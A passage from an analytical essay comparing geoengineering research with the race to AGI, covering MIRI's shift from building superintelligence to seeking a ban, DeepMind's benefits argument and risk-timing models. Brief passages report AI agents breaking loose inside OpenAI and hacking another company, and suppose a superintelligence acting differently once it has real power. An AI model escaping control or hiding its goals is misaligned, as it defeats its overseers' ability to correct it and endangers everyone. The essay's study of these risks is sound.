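A scientist's stake is different from an investor's. A university researcher who found that the particles would ruin the monsoon would have an important paper, but the same finding would leave Stardust with a product that no government should buy. The growth of the academic field is therefore weaker evidence for the critics than the arrival of one well-funded company, though some academics would surely find it hard to abandon an idea after twenty years of work.

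The remaining mechanism is normalisation, in which an idea comes to seem like an ordinary policy option because respectable people keep studying it. Solar geoengineering has become more respectable since 2006. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Who Funds and Who Pays* (2026), written by opponents of the technology, attributes its entry into mainstream climate discussions in significant part to increased funding. Worsening warming could also have attracted both the money and the attention.

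Attention can also make an idea less acceptable. Since 2023, American legislators have introduced 133 bills against solar geoengineering or weather modification in 38 states, and three states have adopted bans, according to Solar Geoengineering Updates (2026). Opposition stopped the Swedish balloon before it flew. Research has made geoengineering easier to discuss, but so far it hasn't brought deployment much closer.

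### If somebody else acts first

Researchers reply that ignorance is dangerous too. *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that opponents of research increase the risks from both climate change and geoengineering. A government under pressure after a terrible heatwave might start spraying particles anyway, without knowing how this would affect other countries' rain. *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?* (Roberts, 2026) reports that experts still disagree by a factor of two about some of the particles' basic physics.

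How much research is justified depends partly on who might deploy the technology. *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* (Horton, Smith and Keith, 2025) considers a plan to cool the planet by one degree by mid-century. The plan would need at least a hundred specialised aircraft, which only ten countries could manage, and only the United States and China could continue it against strong opposition. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) also considers it unlikely that a rogue player could take control of the Earth's temperature.

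The possibility that a lone billionaire might deploy solar geoengineering is a poor reason for a large research programme, but the possibility that the US or Chinese government might do so is a better one. Other countries would want to detect the particles, predict their effects and show who was responsible for a failed harvest. Models and monitoring would help with all of that, while a better particle or a purpose-built aircraft would mostly help whoever wanted to start deployment. The two kinds of work overlap somewhat, since a particle that did less damage to ozone would be safer but would also make deployment more attractive, much as AI safety research can also advance capabilities. But the argument from ignorance supports the defensive work far more strongly than it supports Stardust's.

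The same finding creates a problem for the non-use agreement. Biermann and colleagues hope that a coalition including the European Union and the African Union could make the technology unacceptable without everyone's support. The agreement might deter funders, but it wouldn't bind the two countries best able to ignore it. But if only two governments could go ahead against strong opposition, an agreement between those two would achieve a lot. They may not want one, because states increasingly seem to pursue the technology for strategic advantage, according to *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026).

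### Where research ends and use begins

Marcia McNutt, then president of the National Academy of Sciences, compared geoengineering to AI in 2021, saying that scientists should ask the public "not just can we, but should we?" Geoengineering researchers have more time to ask than AI researchers do, because most of their work is far from deployment. *Data to evaluate the regional impacts of stratospheric aerosol injection* (Zarakas, Chay et al., 2026) points out that climate models let them study the effects without the risks of outdoor experiments. An outdoor test that released less material than an airliner would also be far from deployment, since serious cooling would take a million tonnes or more a year.

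The separation between research and use gets weaker as the experiments get bigger. Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap* divides research on aerosol injection into phases with gates between them. Small outdoor experiments would cost $70 million to $150 million. Tests of how particles spread around the globe would cost up to $1.14 billion and remove about two-thirds of the uncertainty about how well the particles cool. In the last phase, "monitored cooling", researchers would use the technology and check whether its real effects matched their predictions.

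AI researchers reach that point much sooner. Some of their work, such as theory or experiments on small, weak systems, resembles climate modelling. But a company that trains a more capable model to find out what it can do also has a model it can sell. It can deploy the model by giving customers access, whereas deploying solar geoengineering would require building a hundred aircraft first. Developers also learn things from releases that they couldn't learn in the laboratory, so they have both scientific and financial reasons to release a model.

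The market makes the difference larger. Nobody can buy a cooler climate for themselves alone, so Stardust can't sell what it set out to make until a government makes a public and very controversial decision, which the company has reasons to encourage. It may also make smaller sales before then. *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (Kushnir, December 2026) argued that engineered particles could help build the measuring tools that any decision would require. AI companies can sell each model on the way to AGI without waiting for anyone to decide whether the world wants AGI, and use the income to train the next one. They also say that others will build AGI if they don't. A public research programme can recommend stopping and still count as a success, but a company that reached the same conclusion about AGI would have to give up its main goal.

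## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute: from planning AGI to seeking a ban

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, set out to build superintelligence but later gave up that goal. Its founders started it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence because they wanted a superhuman AI as soon as possible. Its staff now campaign for a worldwide halt to such work. MIRI had no investors or customers to disappoint, so it could change course more easily than an AI company could, but doing so still took more than twenty years.

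### The plan of 2000

The goal came from *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), which Eliezer Yudkowsky drafted in 1999 and published on 1 January 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. He proposed that programmers write a "seed AI", less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself. Each redesign would make it better at redesigning itself, until it was far more intelligent than people. He wanted this finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005.

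He was in a hurry because he already feared extinction, but from nanotechnology, the engineering of machines from individual atoms. He thought it was the invention most likely to wipe out humanity, and that a superintelligence could prevent this. "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology," he wrote. To go faster, he hoped to give away the core software, so that companies would improve it for their own profit, and to find rich supporters in Silicon Valley. He expected some opposition from governments, and thought supporters should fight any attempt to regulate AI, or evade the rules if they passed. He also considered moving the project to Australia or China.

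By 2010 there had been neither a nanotechnological war nor a seed AI. If Yudkowsky had met his deadline, he would have exposed everyone to an untested superintelligence to escape a danger that had not arrived by then. Anyone who rushes to build something dangerous because they expect something worse could make the same mistake.

According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, the founders assumed that an AI more intelligent than people would also be more moral. The early documents are a little less naive. The institute's first tax forms gave its mission as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and in April 2001 Yudkowsky announced in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that the institute would "directly implement the Singularity" by building the first superhuman AI. Two months later, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described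 the design features that would make such a system benevolent. Yudkowsky was evidently thinking about how to make an AI kind before he fully accepted how dangerous an unkind one would be, which MIRI's official history dates to between 2000 and 2003.

### Building a friendly one first

After recognising the danger, MIRI still planned to build a superintelligence, but more carefully. It now wanted to do so before anyone built a badly designed AI, whereas earlier it had wanted to do so before anyone developed nanotechnology. For several years the staff mostly tried to recruit people. Yudkowsky's blog posts about reasoning and AI led to the discussion site LessWrong, and the institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012.

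In 2013 the institute took its present name and announced a shift to mathematical research on friendly AI (MIRI, 2013). It also rewrote its mission, and its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, explained in *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013) that he and Yudkowsky had compromised on the wording. MIRI would do research, raise awareness, give advice and, "as necessary", build a superhuman AI with humane and stable goals. Muehlhauser hoped it wouldn't be necessary, but wrote that Yudkowsky usually talked as though MIRI or something equivalent to it would build the AI. Both positions fit the view that somebody will build AGI anyway, and Muehlhauser thought superintelligence was probably inevitable.

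That October, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed strategy with three sceptical outsiders: Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell; the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt; and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky says that civilisation doesn't seem to be making AI friendly on its own, "so our mission: just go do it". He says the work doesn't have to happen "in MIRI's basement", but he has little hope of approaching some careless project thirty years later and handing over results that would make its AI safe.

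He thought developers had to design for safety from the beginning. If an AI behaved well in 10,000 simulations, its developers could be confident about another simulation of the same kind, but not about the real world, where a superintelligent system would have options that no weaker system had during the tests. A system that rewrites itself is an even harder case, because one bad change to the part that sets its goals could distort every later version.

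Amodei doubted that an AI would be dangerous just because nobody understood how its perception worked, since the AI might understand the limits of its own components. Steinhardt thought that the more safety research people did in advance, the later in development they could add safety to a system. Both disagreed with Yudkowsky about how hard alignment is. If Steinhardt was right, safety researchers could help whoever was building AGI, but if Yudkowsky was right, they had to start their own project or stop everyone else's.

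MIRI spent the next few years on theory that was far removed from building anything. Its researchers studied how an ideal reasoner should make decisions when it is uncertain about mathematics, or when it can change its own program. In 2017, worried that superhuman AI might arrive fairly soon, they added research that involved much more engineering, and in 2018 they decided to keep most new results private by default. Timelines Wiki attributes the policy to the risk of spreading sensitive work. Secrecy is a sensible precaution against safety research helping others build more capable AI, but it also made the research hard for outsiders to evaluate.

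### Giving up on alignment in time

In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that the research it began in 2017 had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep concentrating on it. They spent two years looking for another plan.

Two developments in 2023 changed their minds about politics, according to the strategy update. OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of the staff more than they had expected, which made the problem look more urgent. People outside the field also took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. In March, Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, and the article was the magazine's most-read page for a week. In November, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a forum by asking all the attendees for their p(doom), their estimate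 of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.

MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended, and his *Written statement* (Bourgon, 2023) still introduced MIRI as an institute that studied how to make superhuman AI safe. A few weeks later, MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. By May 2024, its objective was to persuade the major powers to "shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide". If governments weren't ready for that, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the laws and technical means to halt a dangerous project or the whole field later.

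Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, disagreed in a footnote to the strategy update. She argued that MIRI was better at research than at public campaigning, and would do more good by persuading regulators and AI companies with technical evidence. One reader objected that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, too few to conclude much from their failure. The reader pointed out that physicists had spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein showed they didn't need it.

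That is a good argument against believing that alignment is impossible, but MIRI worried mainly about running out of time. The reader thought a solution might take ten years or much less. In autumn 2023, most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll about when AGI would arrive, and their median answer was nine years. If AGI arrived in nine years and the solution took the full ten, the solution would come too late.

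The change also bears on whether safety researchers sincerely believe that nobody can stop AGI. MIRI's leaders wrote that until recently they had much more hope in a technical solution than in an international agreement, whose difficulties seemed obvious. They started asking for an agreement once they thought it was more feasible, as you would expect if doubts about feasibility had really been holding them back. But they had hardly tested their earlier view. They said they had spent most of their time on research and on talking to technical people, and that politicians' interest surprised them. In 2000 Yudkowsky had also thought a complete ban unlikely in the United States, but at the time he would have tried to evade one, and people can easily neglect to check whether something is possible when they don't want it to happen.

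### The book and the draft treaty

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their central claim, which MIRI (2025) quotes in its fundraising appeal, is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They say they mean this literally. One of their core ideas is that developers grow modern AI systems rather than craft them. Training produces a system that performs well, but nobody writes its goals or can reliably read them afterwards, so developers could easily end up with a superintelligence whose goals differ from the ones they intended.

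The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* non-fiction list and divided reviewers. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, recalled asking MIRI why he should fund it instead of groups with more impressive staff or a more famous spokesman. MIRI's answer was "moral clarity". Alexander added that most people in AI safety, himself included, are uncertain and confused.

In the book's online supplement, *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that disagreement about the danger of AI is a sign of an immature field. Immaturity usually keeps people safe, they say, because physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter couldn't have made an atomic bomb. But companies can make powerful AI systems without understanding them, as if physicists could grow bigger and bigger bombs while still arguing about how they worked.

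This is a strong argument for caution but a weaker one for the book's title, because if the field is as immature as alchemy, it is hard to see how anyone can be so sure of the result. A defender could say that ignorance makes failure likely, just as a rocket built by people who didn't understand fuel would probably explode. That seems right, and probable failure is enough to justify a halt, but it doesn't establish that everyone dies. The supplement also contrasts AI with the Manhattan Project, where it supposes practically every scientist would have agreed that global thermonuclear war could be a catastrophe. Governments built thermonuclear weapons anyway, so even a consensus on the dangers of AI might not stop anyone from building it.

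MIRI published a draft treaty with the book, then a fuller version that November. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances in AI while letting people keep using current, safe systems. The halt would last until development could continue without catastrophic risks. MIRI calls this a prohibition, but it is also a moratorium with a condition attached, rather like the ban the mirror-life scientists proposed.

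Enforcing the agreement would mean monitoring computer chips. Training the most powerful systems takes large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors could count. Anthrax is easier to hide because a flask of it fits in a refrigerator. MIRI's governance team has studied whether chip monitoring could work well enough, and hopes for tamper-resistant hardware that would reveal how its owner uses it. In December 2025 the team was only beginning to work out the specific laws and technical steps. The agreement would become harder to enforce if researchers learned to train dangerous systems with fewer chips.

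Some countries might also refuse to join. Yudkowsky has written that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that breaks such an agreement. The threat could deter a small country, but carrying it out against a nuclear power might start a war that would kill billions of people. Someone who thinks superintelligence almost certainly means extinction may accept that danger, but someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent would need much more persuading.

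MIRI's *Announcing* (June 2026) describes the treaty as a demonstration that a halt is possible. It adds that MIRI's governance team compared four ways of governing AI and found that only a halt avoided an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. The team isn't an independent judge of this, because MIRI campaigns for a halt, though no other group has held as many different positions on the question as MIRI has. Also in June, Anthropic said the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt work on the most advanced AI, and MIRI asked its supporters to use the opportunity to press politicians for an international halt.

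MIRI has kept to that position since. In September, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) looked back on a year in which AI agents had broken loose inside OpenAI and then hacked another company. A later MIRI update mentioned such incidents and the calls from AI companies' leaders and employees for a possible slowdown, and said that the global conversation on AI had begun. The institute still does a small amount of alignment research.

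### What MIRI would accept later

MIRI's leaders do not want to prohibit superintelligence forever. They write in a footnote to the 2024 strategy update that they would consider it "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed it. Their warnings are also conditional. MIRI (2026) predicts catastrophe if superhuman AI is built "using present methods", and MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts it if anyone develops superhuman AI this decade.

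People at MIRI have described more than one route to eventually building AGI. In its official history, the institute calls for a stop until somebody has solved alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares think people shouldn't attempt alignment at all at their current intelligence. They think people should first make themselves more intelligent, for instance by uploading, which means copying a person's brain into a computer as a working simulation. The enhanced people could then work on alignment. Part of Soares's argument is that regulators would struggle to recognise when it became safe to go ahead with AGI. He thinks uploads or enhanced people carry far lower risks, and that success with them is much easier to recognise.

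Torres could fairly point out that the leaders of the most pessimistic group in AI safety hope for a superintelligence, and that they would reach it by first creating a new kind of human being. This is more or less what Torres says the movement has always wanted. Many people who would gladly sign a treaty against superintelligence would hate the idea of uploading anyone. Uploads might also be less safe than Soares suggests, since an uploaded researcher running at a hundred times normal speed could work on AGI a hundred times faster.

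But the objection infers from people's behaviour that they want AGI, and MIRI shows that this inference is unreliable. Its leaders badly want superintelligence, yet they are trying to stop everyone from building it. If anything, their warning is more credible because they are arguing against something they would love to have. Adamala and Glass were persuasive for the same reason when they gave up a mirror cell they had hoped to make.

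Yudkowsky and Soares's hopes for superintelligence would matter more at the end of a halt. Somebody would have to decide whether alignment was solved, and a person who thinks it would be a tragedy never to build superintelligence might be tempted to say yes too early. For now Yudkowsky and Soares seem more likely to say yes too late, because they have a low opinion of the field's progress, but an agreement meant to last for decades shouldn't depend on the temperament of its first supporters.

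### Did safety advocates start the race?

Torres makes a separate charge in the 2024 Salon article *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*. Torres argues that no one has done more to speed up the race to AGI than the people who warn about it, and that there probably wouldn't be a race without them.

Much of the charge concerns personal connections and funding. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Summit in 2006 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, who had already offered to match up to $100,000 of donations to the institute. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at the 2010 Summit, around the time they were founding DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. Afterwards Hassabis asked Thiel for money at Thiel's house, and Thiel offered $1.85 million. The next year Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested in DeepMind too.

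Tallinn has called AGI "by far the biggest risk" of this century, and Torres writes that Yudkowsky's blog posts convinced him of the danger. In 2014 Tallinn helped found the Future of Life Institute, which warns about that risk. In 2021 he put $25 million into Anthropic and led its first large funding round, worth $124 million. In 2023 he was among the first to sign the institute's open letter asking AI companies to pause for six months.

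Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI", helped DeepMind get funding and was "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". He added that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it. Torres admits that Altman was partly trolling a critic, so the remark is weaker evidence than an investment. But the *New York Times* also reported that Yudkowsky and his writings played key roles in creating both companies.

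Torres counts Altman, Amodei, Legg and Elon Musk as "doomers" because each has said that AGI might kill everyone. Counting this way turns any founder who worries about their own product into a safety advocate who started a company, so part of the charge is true by definition. The charge is more informative about people like Tallinn and Yudkowsky, who are known mainly for their warnings and did help to create at least two of the leading AI companies.

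It is much harder to show that there would otherwise have been no race. Elsewhere in the article, Torres makes a more careful claim that fits the evidence better, writing that without the Summit, DeepMind might not have got started, "or at least not when it did". In 2010 few investors would pay for AGI research, so Thiel's $1.85 million may have mattered a lot. Tallinn's $25 million probably mattered less, because by 2021 AI was attracting large investors. Amazon later put $4 billion into Anthropic.

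Other people were also working on the technology. In the 2013 conversation, Amodei already assumed that Google would probably be the one to build a machine with human-like vision. In 2017, Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Once such models could write and program, they would have attracted money even if no one had read Yudkowsky. Without the safety advocates, a race would probably still have started, but a few years later and between somewhat different companies. Those extra years might have been valuable, though, because MIRI says it lost hope in alignment mainly for lack of time.

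Torres offers an explanation other than utopian motives, saying that many advocates thought somebody would build AGI eventually and that they were the best people to do it, so they "inadvertently" started a race. That describes Yudkowsky's position in 2013 quite well. Torres concludes that governments shouldn't listen to these people, and compares them to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then demands to be captain. The comparison suits a founder who asks to lead the way to safe AGI, but not MIRI, which is asking governments to stop everybody, including any friendly AI project of its own.

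MIRI has only partly acknowledged this history in public. Its official history says that its founders wanted to speed up progress towards superhuman AI, and that "our efforts failed to prevent the current emergency". MIRI thus admits that it didn't stop the race, but doesn't mention that it may have helped to start it. The entry on the Singularity Summit describes a conference on AI, robotics and regenerative medicine, and leaves out DeepMind.

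Anyone who argues that superintelligence is dangerous must also argue that it is possible and extremely powerful, and some listeners will want to build it. MIRI still takes that risk whenever it warns the public. The risk is smaller than it was in 2010, because the people most able to build a superintelligence already know about the idea and have billions of dollars to spend on it.

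## Google DeepMind: building for the benefits

While MIRI campaigns to stop everyone from building superintelligence, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is trying to build AGI because it expects AGI to do a great deal of good. Thirty researchers, including DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, explained this in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025), the paper that prompted Heidy Khlaaf's complaint that AGI is too ill-defined to evaluate. They concede that AGI would do no harm if nobody built it, but reject that solution because it would mean giving up "massive benefits", which they believe outweigh the risks as long as developers take suitable precautions.

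If this argument is sound, DeepMind would be right to build AGI even if it had no rivals. The argument would also explain why biologists could give up mirror bacteria, which promised very little benefit, while AI researchers shouldn't give up AGI.

### What DeepMind expects from AGI

Shah and colleagues define AGI as a system that does at least as well as the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They think somebody could plausibly build one by 2030.

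The first benefit they name is higher living standards. They cite an estimate that each dollar spent on research returns at least $4 to society, and perhaps more than $20, and they expect AGI to make research much more productive. They also cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who calculated that if AGI gave everyone on Earth the living standard of a comfortable person in a rich country, world output would rise tenfold, a gain he valued at $13,500 trillion. Better teaching could also be worth a lot. Even before the pandemic, 57 per cent of ten-year-olds in low- and middle-income countries couldn't read a simple text. If every child in the world learned basic skills, the economy would be 56 per cent larger by 2100 than otherwise.

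The second benefit is faster science, because many copies of an AGI could work on a problem at once and combine findings from more fields than one person could master. The third is that individuals and small organisations could do work that now takes a large institution.

Most of this evidence isn't about AGI. The return on research spending shows that research is worth funding, whoever does it. Children can learn to read from teachers or from software much weaker than AGI, and the tutoring experiment in the paper used GPT-4, which came out in 2023. The main scientific example is a system built only to study materials, which discovered 2.2 million new crystals, 380,000 of them stable.

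Shah and colleagues also say that the benefits outweigh the risks without estimating the probability of catastrophe. They leave the new dangers of superintelligence for future work, although they see no reason why AI should stop improving at the human level. They put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to stop, writing that "decisions taken to forego such benefits require significant evidence and careful consideration". The mirror-life scientists, by contrast, asked for strong evidence of safety before anyone went ahead.

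### How much risk the benefits could justify

Suppose that an average life is worth *v* without AGI and *V* with it. Building AGI has a probability *p* of killing everyone, an outcome worth zero. Building AGI is then better than never building it if

(1 − *p*) × *V* > *v*, which means *p* < 1 − *v*/*V*.

If AGI would make life 25 per cent better, *v*/*V* is 0.8, and any risk below 20 per cent is worth taking. The limit is 50 per cent if AGI would make life twice as good, and about 2 per cent if it would make life 2 per cent better.

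DeepMind doesn't give a value for *p*, but others have tried to estimate it. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. More than half thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. If *p* is exactly 10 per cent, AGI would have to make life more than 11 per cent better to be worth building. It is reasonable to hope for that much improvement, so the benefits argument deserves serious consideration even from people who find a one-in-ten chance of extinction horrifying.

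The calculation makes several assumptions, some of which favour the builders. It assumes that AGI delivers all the benefits if it doesn't kill everyone, but a few companies or governments might keep most of them. It treats death as the worst possible outcome. It also adds up gains and losses across people, so a large gain for one person can make up for a risk to another.

The assumption that a world without AGI faces no catastrophes of its own favours stopping. If that world had a 5 per cent chance of destroying itself in some way that AGI would prevent, the limit in the first example would rise from 20 to 24 per cent. If AGI would improve later lives in the same proportion, counting future generations does not by itself change the limit, because it multiplies *v* and *V* by the same number.

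The most important assumption is that people must choose between building AGI now and never building it. MIRI's leaders and many other opponents want AGI to be built eventually, so the builders also need an argument against waiting.

### What a year's delay costs

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.73 per cent. Suppose that AGI, if it went well, would end all deaths. A year's delay would then cost the lives of 0.73 per cent of the people now alive. It would be worth it for them as a group if it reduced the risk of catastrophe by about 0.7 percentage points. (Slightly less would do when the risk is high, because some of the people who died while waiting would have died in the catastrophe anyway.)

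Whether a year of safety work could achieve that depends on how dangerous AGI is to begin with. If the risk is 20 per cent, researchers would need to remove only about 3 per cent of that risk in a year, which sounds manageable, but if it is 1 per cent, they would need to remove nearly three-quarters of it. The case for hurrying is therefore much stronger if AGI is already fairly safe, and DeepMind's paper doesn't include its authors' view of how safe it is.

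This calculation favors the builders, since no medicine would end all deaths. If AGI prevented half of them, a reduction of less than 0.4 points would be enough to justify the delay. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that the world is no more dangerous during the delay and that safety research continues. The result would be the same if new cures took ten years to reach patients, because a year's delay would still lead to a year's deaths, ten years later.

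The calculation also counts only people alive today. Someone who cares equally about everyone who will ever live should be far more patient.

### The same philosopher on both sides

Nick Bostrom has worked out both answers. His *Astronomical Waste* (2003) begins with what seems like an argument for extreme haste. It estimates that each second of delay in settling our local supercluster loses the potential for more than 10 trillion human lives, even counting only biological lives.

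This doesn't justify haste, though, for the same reason that the billion-year civilisation described earlier would lose little by waiting. Bostrom estimated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He concluded that anyone who wants to maximise the total wellbeing of everyone who ever lives should put safety first. Someone who cares only about existing people should give more weight to speed, since those people will die if the technology comes too late.

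Bostrom (2026) develops this second view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, and he replies that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. He compares humanity to a heart patient who is considering a dangerous operation and will die fairly soon without it.

In his simplest model, people have 40 more years to live on average. If superintelligence goes well, everyone has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately is better than never launching it if (1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40, so any risk below 97 per cent is acceptable. This is the earlier formula with a very large *V*. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

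He then allows for waiting. The risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at a steady rate *r* as safety research progresses, while people die at a rate *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one. The best time to launch is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or immediately if that is negative. In other words, people should wait until the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). Most of the resulting delays are less than ten years. Long waits make sense only if the risk is very high and safety research makes steady but slow progress.

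These short delays depend heavily on one simplification. To get an average of 40 more years of life, Bostrom gives everyone the same 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. That implies about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the rate of 170,000 a day that he cites. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives an optimal delay of eight months with his death rate, when the risk is still nearly 19 per cent. With the real death rate of 0.73 per cent, it gives a delay of nearly 12 years, when the risk is about 6 per cent. The true optimum would be somewhat shorter than 12 years, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, but much longer than eight months.

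The simplification matters less in Bostrom's more elaborate models, which discount the future by 3 per cent a year and assume that safety research speeds up once an AGI exists, because researchers could then test the real system and use it in their work. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after that. In these models, the best plan is often to develop AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely. When he lowered the death rate before launch almost to zero, the best pause became longer, but not dramatically.

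That plan depends on the burst of safety progress. Yudkowsky would expect tests on a confined system to show little about how a superintelligence would behave once it had real power. The plan also requires that someone be able to pause, and Bostrom notes that the leading developer is only a few months ahead of its competitors.

He says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy, and the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. Some readers drew a policy from it anyway. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the argument in *Import AI 445* under a heading that ended "so we should go for it". Häggström, who is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65, called the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances in *Full speed ahead*.

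### Growth or longer lives?

The economist Charles Jones asks a question closer to DeepMind's, because he starts with living standards. In the first model in Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI makes consumption grow at a rate *g* but carries a risk δ of extinction for each year that people use it. They should keep using it as long as

δ × *v*(*c*) ≤ *g*,

where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For an average American, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and annual consumption is about $40,000, so *v*(*c*) is about 6.

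If AI brings growth of 10 per cent a year and a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction, people should stop using it when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and people should use AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer at a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 per cent. If the annual risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, they shouldn't start at all.

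In his second model, Jones replaces the annual risk with a single gamble, taken when people adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
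| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, unlimited consumption would make an average American's life only a sixth better, and ordinary growth would provide about half of that gain anyway. Longer life is worth much more, because extra years don't lose their value the way extra consumption does.

These results are a problem for DeepMind's argument. Economists often use a γ of 2 or more, and at that level faster growth alone would justify only a risk of less than 5 per cent. More than half of the researchers in the 2024 survey put the risk at 10 per cent or higher. If they are right, AGI is worth the risk only if it also makes people live much longer. Shah and colleagues say far less about longer lives than about growth.

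Caring more about future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI only makes people richer, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, because extinction would destroy so much. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90 per cent, because all those generations would live longer too. Jones admits that his model treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people. Many people would consider the first worse, because it could end humanity.

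He also leaves out the possibility of making AI safer first, which Jones (2025) considers in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* Americans' usual willingness to pay for safety implies that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. In most of Jones's scenarios, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified, even if future generations are given no weight. For the United States, that would be roughly $300 billion a year. According to the 2025 headcount, about 1,100 people were working on AI safety full-time. A company that justifies AGI by its expected benefits should, by the same reasoning, want far more spending on safety than anyone has yet offered to fund.

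### Who agreed to the operation?

Unlike Bostrom's heart patient, who decides for himself whether to have surgery, DeepMind would take the risk of building AGI on behalf of eight billion people, most of whom have never been asked.

An average doesn't show how differently the gamble would affect people. Suppose AGI would give everyone 20 more years. A woman of 80 with ten years left should accept a risk of up to 67 per cent, while a child with 75 years left should refuse anything above 21 per cent. Bostrom discusses such conflicts at length and thinks that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose. But he is describing what would be in their interests, and they might not agree.

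The people making the decision may also be unusually willing to take risks. Jones (2025) suggests in a set of slides that entrepreneurs may not be very risk averse, which would put them near the top row of his table. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher one. Better safety techniques might then fail to make the world safer, because a developer who would have waited at a risk of 40 per cent might launch at 20 per cent.

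A builder can fairly answer that stopping also imposes a risk without consent, since the people who would die of cancer during a moratorium haven't agreed to it either. Neither choice can wait for everybody's permission. But societies usually settle such questions through governments, and a company has no comparable authority. The limited evidence on public opinion doesn't support the builders, since most Americans in the polls described earlier thought AI was already moving too fast.

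### If digital minds count

So far, human extinction has counted as zero. Some philosophers think that AI systems could have experiences that matter morally, in which case a world run by happy machines would be worth something even with no people in it. Call its value *C*. Building AGI is then better than not building it if

(1 − *p*) × *V* + *p* × *C* > *v*.

If *C* is greater than *v*, this holds even when extinction is certain.

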